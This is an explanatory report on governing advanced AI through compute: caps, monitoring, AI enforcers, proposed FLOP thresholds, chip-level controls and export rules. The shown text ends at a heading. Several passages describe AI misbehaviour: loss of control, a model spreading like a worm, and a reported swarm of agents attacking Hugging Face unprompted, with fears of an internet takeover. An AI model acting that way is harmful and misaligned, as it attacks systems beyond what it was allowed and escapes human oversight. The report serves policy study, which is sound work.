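# Compute caps and surveillance as instruments for governing advanced AI

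## What are these instruments, and why govern AI through its hardware?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government can count AI chips, decide who may buy them, or set conditions on how their owners use them. The United States already does some of this through export controls on advanced chips. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to go much further because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that courts could not remedy afterwards. They propose binding limits on computing power, standing surveillance of large data centres, and AI systems that police other AI systems. Penalties for harmful content are an older tool that addresses some of the same dangers.

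### Compute and how to measure it

"Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one of the many additions or multiplications an AI model performs. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip usually used as the reference, has a peak speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s, so running at full speed for a day it performs nearly 10^20 FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's speed, so one newer chip may count as several.

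To train a model, the developer's chips process an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took something like 10^25 FLOP, based on a comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) with the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, which needed about a hundred times less. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the case for governing AI through compute. But popular models run in many copies at once, and Amazon's cloud business has put inference at 90% of its machine-learning work.

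In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size that Amazon announced in 2023, would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their peak. It would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

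Developers pay for such clusters because more compute has reliably produced better models. Over thirteen years, the compute behind notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold, doubling about every six months. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, as Sastry and colleagues report, so cheaper chips explain less than a hundredfold of that growth. Bigger budgets and clusters explain most of the rest. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", regular curves that show how a model's score on its training task improves as compute rises. The curves predict particular skills less well, so compute is a useful but rough proxy for what a model can do.

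### What the instruments are supposed to prevent

Advocates of strict limits worry first about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Sastry and colleagues mention a future model that might spread itself through networks like a computer worm. A second worry is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, even if the AI doesn't act independently. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has warned of biological attacks with "casualties potentially in the millions or more" in an essay excerpted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay also discusses the danger that a government or company will use AI to seize power and dominate everyone else. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote. This danger complicates the case for compute caps and surveillance, because whoever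 controls the world's compute would already hold much of that power.

### The case for hardware

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Their paper has nineteen authors, several of whom were at OpenAI at the time. Heim and colleagues call suspicion of industry bias in the paper "healthy". But its central observations are mostly about physical objects, and outsiders can check them.

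Detection is possible because frontier training (the training of the most capable models of the day) takes tens of thousands of chips. They fill buildings up to several football fields in size and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. By one estimate cited in the paper, only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. The paper acknowledges that detection has limits, because an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph of one does not show anything about the models inside.

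Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. The skill of a research team also matters a great deal to AI progress, but there is no comparable unit for measuring it.

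A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI compute. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor into one unit. Outside China, most customers who rent compute rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

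A rule binding these few firms would therefore cover nearly every advanced AI chip when it is made or rented. However, the paper's market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and the paper warns that concentration can change. Export controls may speed that change by giving China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than hardware. Once someone publishes a dataset or a method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models are also hard to control, because their weights are files that someone can steal or a developer can post online.

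In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that arms control is far harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count nuclear weapons, whereas "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". The case for governing compute is that turning those concepts into a frontier model still takes a building full of chips. This holds only while dangerous capabilities require large amounts of compute. Heim and colleagues accept this limit, and judge compute controls most suitable for risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, and some specialised models never needed much.

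Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, as they do with most products, but give two reasons why this would fall short. First, a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators could not find every deployment, especially after a theft. Second, the damage can spread far beyond the place of use. A pathogen design, for example, can circulate without AI once it exists. They conclude that for the worst risks, control has to start during development, when the hardware is large and visible.

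The paper groups what governments can do with compute under visibility, allocation and enforcement:

- Visibility means knowing who develops and uses powerful AI. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, for example, or chip makers could enter each sale in an international registry.
- Allocation means steering compute towards some actors and away from others. Subsidised computing for universities does this, and so do export controls. A government could also buy up a large reserve and release it slowly or quickly to change the pace of progress.
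- Enforcement means using the hardware to make a rule stick. A chip might connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, or a large training run might need digital approval from several parties, somewhat as nuclear weapons need authorisation codes. Heim and colleagues describe the approval scheme as speculative, and the chips with restricted connections did not exist when they wrote.

### Four instruments

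A compute cap is a binding upper limit on the FLOP used to train one model, the speed or size of a chip cluster, or the number of chips that factories produce. A compute threshold, which is weaker, is an amount above which some legal duty applies. Biden's 10^26 FLOP figure was a threshold because a developer could lawfully cross it after notifying the government. General caps on training remain proposals as of December 2026.

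Compute monitoring collects information on where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. The least intrusive forms use information that cloud companies already have, such as how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and with how much internet traffic. These records can help distinguish training from inference, because a cluster running inference constantly exchanges data with users, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. More intrusive forms would record the computations themselves. Monitoring does not by itself prevent anyone from using compute, but without it regulators would have to trust developers to comply with a cap.

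An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects, judges or acts against breaches of a rule. It might only read data-centre logs and pass suspicious cases to a human inspector, or it might shut down a cluster on its own judgement. The main attraction is speed, because AI agents can act faster than human officials can read about their actions.

A content penalty is a fine, a criminal sentence or a damages award for producing or spreading harmful material, such as instructions for making a pathogen or a fabricated sexual image of a real person. It requires no control over hardware. Heim and colleagues think penalties after the fact suit many of the harms that AI causes, and reserve advance controls for harms so large that no one could pay for them afterwards. A fine is also of little use if the catastrophe has destroyed the company that owes it or the court that would enforce it.

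The instruments also differ in when they act:

| Instrument | Before training | During training | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Limits chip production or cluster size | Forbids runs above the limit | Limits large-scale inference, if the cap covers whole clusters | No direct role |
| Compute monitoring | Tracks chip sales and locations | Reveals large runs | Shows who operates large deployments | Helps trace the operator |
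| AI enforcer | Checks chip records | Flags or halts forbidden runs | Detects or blocks dangerous uses | Gathers evidence or decides cases |
| Content penalty | Deters at most | Deters at most | Deters production and spread | Punishes and compensates |

### The call for a slower pace in September 2026

The debate over limits on AI reached a wide public in the late summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a July statement named "Pacing the Frontier", and that no single company was in a position to slow down alone. The statement asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, which it said the world currently "lacks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went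 further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Then, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within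 six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The essay also answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody could say what the extra time was for. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that another year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. That is an informed guess about how research will go, and the case for any delay depends heavily on it.

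*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI was first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and, in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who added that the details needed work.

They endorsed something short of a compute cap. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. This "pacing" does not halt training, and the steps as Amodei lists them set no limit in chips or FLOP. Hardware matters here because of the rivalry with China. Amodei reasons that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and chip controls protect that lead. Anthropic's policy chief,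 Sarah Heck, accordingly asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models, with the power to stop unsafe ones, as *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the same day.

Critics doubted the motive behind the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate power in Anthropic, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race. Karpf's objection is harder to answer because it holds even if Amodei is sincere.

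Governments were less receptive than the companies. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", and President Trump showed no interest in a slowdown. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

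Nobody had yet settled how to measure a slower pace of AI development. Anton Leicht said in the interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the standard might refer to what models can do, how much computing power goes where, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

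## What exactly would a compute cap limit, and where would it be set?

The strictest detailed proposal for a compute cap would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, while the loosest would allow a thousand times as much. The proposals also limit different quantities, and capping one does not necessarily limit the others.

### What a cap could count

A cap on total training FLOP applies to each model, regardless of the hardware or training time. A cap on cluster speed, in FLOP/s, applies to a group of connected chips. It slows training but doesn't limit total compute, because a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. A cap on chips outside monitored sites lets a company own as many chips as it can afford, as long as it keeps nearly all of them where inspectors can watch.

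Governments could also limit how many AI chips factories make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chip-producing countries agree on quotas and license each manufacturer to make its share. One of its precedents is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate demand. A quota would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips, but that stock is already large. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 would use about 0.5 per cent of them.

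A halt to data-centre construction is the least direct kind of cap. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for such a halt, with a size test to decide which data centres it covers. Some people who fear advanced AI oppose the idea. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a ban on new American data centres would not directly address the danger and would leave it possible to build dangerous AI. They write for ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

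A moratorium on new data centers would do little to enforce the stricter caps. A facility that draws 10 megawatts holds about 10,000 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly three days, and owners of existing facilities can replace their chips with faster ones. A moratorium would do more to prevent future training runs that are too large for any site that exists today.

### Thresholds already in law

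Current laws use compute figures too, but only to decide which developers have certain duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and require large developers that train models above it to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers that break these laws can be fined.

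*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as triggers for reporting and evaluation, and the one in President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order as the first. A trigger can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm. If it covers a harmless model, the developer loses time and money on paperwork and tests, whereas a cap at the same level would stop the developer from building the model.

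### Four proposals for a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete plan, a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *How to not build AGI* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a looser cap alongside stricter liability and licensing. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) combines a cap with licences for large training runs and fast computing clusters.

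| Proposal | Ban on training above | Duties from | Limit on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | At most 16 H100-equivalents in any cluster outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No separate figure | Production quotas, with no number |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (reporting) | 10^20 FLOP/s for a model's outputs |
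| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) | 10^19 FLOP/s |

The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, which also interprets Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 FLOP as a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, but the earlier one, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is less definite. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling, and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a threshold than a ban. It proposes that an expert panel revise the level, for instance when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute.

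MIRI's number is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake. MIRI's researchers wanted to let the world keep the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. They did not think the frontier models of late 2025 were that dangerous, but they saw signs that the danger might be close. AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological weapons, and AI seemed to be speeding up research inside the companies. The researchers also expected that any treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better methods would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable in that time.

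The reasons for the treaty's lower figures are more practical. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that amount by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A smaller limit would be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to eight H100s. The body running the treaty could permit larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

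Some governments would have to give up a kind of model that their companies already make. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits on warships so low that the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of them. They accept that such precedents show only that states can agree to such a measure, and that it might still fail for AI.

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train a model when the essay appeared in 2025. The cap is a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that, unless it is quite low, a compute limit probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on liability and safety regulation for that. Aguirre would also let governments adjust the cap as they learn how capability grows with compute.

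Miotti and colleagues say the cap must help prevent extinction for at least 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's safety conditions, including limiting the general intelligence of AI systems, and objects that meeting them would be costly and unpopular. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil had earlier recommended a far lower cap, with a worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT.

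A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped no company in early 2025, but it could now stop the leading ones. If the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled every six months since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest runs of late 2026 use somewhat more than 10^27 FLOP.

### How much time and hardware the limits allow

The time a cluster needs to perform a given amount of computation is that amount divided by the cluster's actual speed. That speed is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times utilisation, the share of the peak that training sustains. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP each second.

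| H100s in the cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

MIRI's two main limits therefore reinforce each other. Someone with the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years by assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. An illegal project could last two years, though that is a long time to keep one going.

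The treaty defines a cluster broadly, because a limit on the number of chips would be much less effective if an owner could spread one training run over several small clusters. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they share a workload over a network. Three eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. A second limit applies to the chips' combined memory, because ample memory makes it easier to train one model across scattered sites.

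A limit on computing speed can restrict training more than a generous cap on total computation does. Miotti and colleagues propose a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If it applied to a training cluster, the fastest legal one would need more than three years at full speed to reach their 10^27 FLOP cap, and most developers would give up before then. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, applies to inference. It restricts how much computation per second an AI system may put into its outputs, so it would also restrict a very capable model after training.

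The compute used to train existing models shows which of them each cap would have blocked. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its model V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, a version trained further to reason through problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. All three exceed MIRI's threshold for a ban, as did 50 to 100 models by mid-2025. GPT-4 took something like 10^25, which is near the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Al Ramiah and colleagues. All four models used less than a fiftieth of 10^27 FLOP.

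MIRI estimates that a training run at its limit costs around a million dollars. The ban would therefore apply to universities and start-ups as well as to the few companies that can pay for the largest clusters.

### What goes into the total

A developer could stay under any of these limits by leaving part of the work out of the count. MIRI's treaty counts every computation that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Regulators would use the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit operations, so switching to shorter number formats would not lower the total.

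Older models need a separate rule. People have already downloaded many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no treaty could realistically stop them from running those copies. MIRI would allow this but ban training these models further with more than 10^23 FLOP. That limit is tight, since the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took several times as much compute.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including work the final model did not strictly need. A narrower rule would encourage companies to argue that a compute-heavy step was not part of the training.

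Data written by other models is harder to deal with. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it some of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. MIRI's definition doesn't count the compute that produced those answers as part of the small model's training run. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* would count it, because they trace a model's computation back through its data and any AI system that produced the data, stopping only where a person made a significant change. That would close the gap in principle, but it would be hard to apply because much text on the internet comes from AI systems, and usually nobody has recorded which ones.

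### Limits built into chips

A law can forbid a training run but can't physically prevent it. Several designs would build the limit into the chips, but they differ in how much they can prevent and how close they are to working.

Restricting speed and bandwidth is the simplest option. In large training runs, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so a chip with slow connections, or one that connects only to an approved list of others, is harder to use in a big cluster. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them, which suggests that skilled engineers can work around a moderate restriction.

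Stricter versions would fix the set of chips that can work together. Al Ramiah and colleagues reported in 2025 that this could be ready in under a year, using network equipment and cabling rules instead of new chips, but they doubted it would stay useful for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that developers could spread training across distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and still get comparable models.

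An expiring licence would give a chip a fixed allowance of computation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner entered a new code from a regulator, which wouldn't require connecting the chip to the internet. The regulator could halt training on chips already installed by refusing to issue new codes. Intel uses a similar method to sell server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. For AI chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues thought manufacturers could add licensing within a year by updating firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. But a well-funded opponent might tamper with the firmware or forge the codes.

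The most ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that supervises it. The second processor would attach a digital receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The hardware could add up the receipts back to the model's random starting weights to get the total for the whole training run, and stop the run at the cap. A simple counter on each chip could not do this, because a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stayed under the limit. In September 2025, flexHEGs were still a concept that needed several years of research.

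Aguirre is more optimistic, and writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of the controls. Scher and colleagues think security on current chips is so limited that the only feasible option, short of destroying the chips, is to gather them in monitored buildings. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards them. Both views can be right, because controls that deter a law-abiding company may not stop an intelligence agency. An international cap has to withstand intelligence agencies, so Scher and colleagues' more cautious view is the safer basis for a treaty.

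### Is FLOP a good enough proxy for danger?

Critics of compute caps object that the total FLOP behind a model is too poor a measure of what it can do. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was close to the state of the art in August 2025, yet its training took about a third as much compute as GPT-4's had more than two years earlier. Better data and methods compensated for the smaller amount of compute. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Researchers understand the effects of these techniques less well than the effects of the main training run.

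Aguirre calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool", since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Scaling laws don't make the limit much more precise, because somebody still has to connect a model's score on its training task to a real ability, such as designing a virus, and because the laws assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI accepts these limitations and concludes that nobody can currently use scaling laws to work out where the danger begins.

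MIRI's researchers reply that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and waiting until afterwards is too late because a sufficiently dangerous model might be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the figure from outside by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that testers thought to look for.

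The reply strongly supports having some limit that applies in advance, but it does much less to justify any particular number. MIRI acknowledges that adopting its treaty would be a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty began. To improve the odds, the treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because FLOP tracks capability more closely when methods don't change. The cap therefore depends on a second, more contentious restriction.

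The choice between testing too late and banning blindly is also somewhat less stark than the reply implies, because a developer can save copies of the model during training for inspectors to test. Under MIRI's treaty, officials could demand these copies from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and order a pause if they found worrying abilities. This would work best on slow runs. A cluster of 1,000 H100s takes about a month to cross that range, which leaves time for tests, but a cluster of 100,000 takes seven hours.

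Lawmakers have more options when a law only imposes duties, because it can single out companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a trigger based on a developer's yearly spending on AI research or compute. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a 2026 essay, reports that Anthropic has proposed replacing a compute threshold with a test of capabilities as training becomes cheaper. The essay accuses the company of seeking rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Lawmakers could use either approach to decide who has to publish a safety plan, but developers couldn't use either one to determine, before training starts, whether a particular model is too dangerous to build.

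The proxy would fail altogether if dangerous AI needed very little compute. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. The commenter argued that no government could enforce a cap that low, so any plan should avoid needing one.

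## Would a cap slow dangerous AI, and for how long?

Chinese AI companies offer the closest thing to a real test of whether compute limits slow developers. American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. No government has capped training for everyone, so this evidence comes from companies that ran short of chips while their rivals did not.

### What happens to developers who run short

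Until late 2026, the controls had a large gap. American law restricted shipments of chips to China, but a data centre in another country could rent the same chips to a Chinese company over the internet. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the Chinese developer looking for such access in Europe.

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to the law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips or passes them on needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into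 a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it adds together the compute of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute abroad, without a licence, to train models that MIRI's treaty would ban. The rule mainly affects the much larger clusters that developers use for frontier models.

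Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so nobody has yet seen the rule's full effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how much losing compute would slow a leading developer. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and according to people familiar with the matter, it thinks the interval could grow to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. This forecast comes from unnamed sources, and the time between releases is a rough measure of progress, because a company could release fewer models that each improve more.

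A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a finished model. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the compute to meet demand (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

Yet K3 also gives reason to doubt the power of compute limits. It nearly matched leading American systems even though Moonshot had comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). A White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). If the official is right, Moonshot had more compute and more help than the controls were supposed to allow, and K3 is weak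 evidence of how a developer would fare under a limit that worked.

Distillation also makes the other Chinese evidence harder to interpret. Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Export controls leave Chinese developers with stronger American models to learn from. A worldwide cap would stop anyone from training stronger models, so it would probably slow Chinese developers more than export controls do.

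Google DeepMind, which has no comparable shortage, has also linked its progress to compute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company credited an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The statement supports the view that compute matters, but it doesn't show how much because it doesn't separate their effects.

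### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

A cap that counts operations weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, put the historical rate of improvement at about threefold a year, meaning that each year developers needed, on average, about a third as much compute as the year before to train a model of the same capability.

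At this rate, the compute needed falls threefold each year, so a hundredfold fall takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train in December 2026 would take 10^22 FLOP by early 2031. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer would then need no approval to train it.

The historical rate is an average and may not continue, so the table also shows a slower and a faster one.

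| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | From 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |

A lower cap provides a longer delay, with each tenfold reduction adding about 2.1 years at the historical rate. If the largest training runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 would keep newly trained models from matching them for about six years, while a cap of 10^27 would provide none of that delay.

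However, the clusters that inspectors need to monitor shrink at the same rate. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and within two and a half years a single H100 could do the same work. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden hardware to reach its "enforcement breaking point", the level at which a measure stops working, before other measures do.

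Better methods also help people who are willing to wait. Sixteen H100s take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If their owner waited a year and a half while training methods became three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would then take 11 months. The whole project would take about two and a half years, half as long as if training had started immediately.

A cap set at today's frontier would slow progress without stopping it. As a simple model, suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods, and that every tenfold increase in this product improves capability by the same amount. Compute has grown about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so the product has grown about twelvefold a year. A cap would freeze compute and leave only the threefold gain in efficiency. Progress would continue at log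 3 / log 12, or about 44%, of its earlier speed, and an advance that used to take one year would take about 2.3 years.

This is close to the doubling that Moonshot expects, but Moonshot's situation differs because it would lose chips it already uses. The model also leaves out any effect the cap might have on research into methods. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow them. But companies that could no longer compete on the size of their training runs would have a stronger reason to invest in efficiency. Z.AI may be an early example. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights.

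### Jumps and longer thinking

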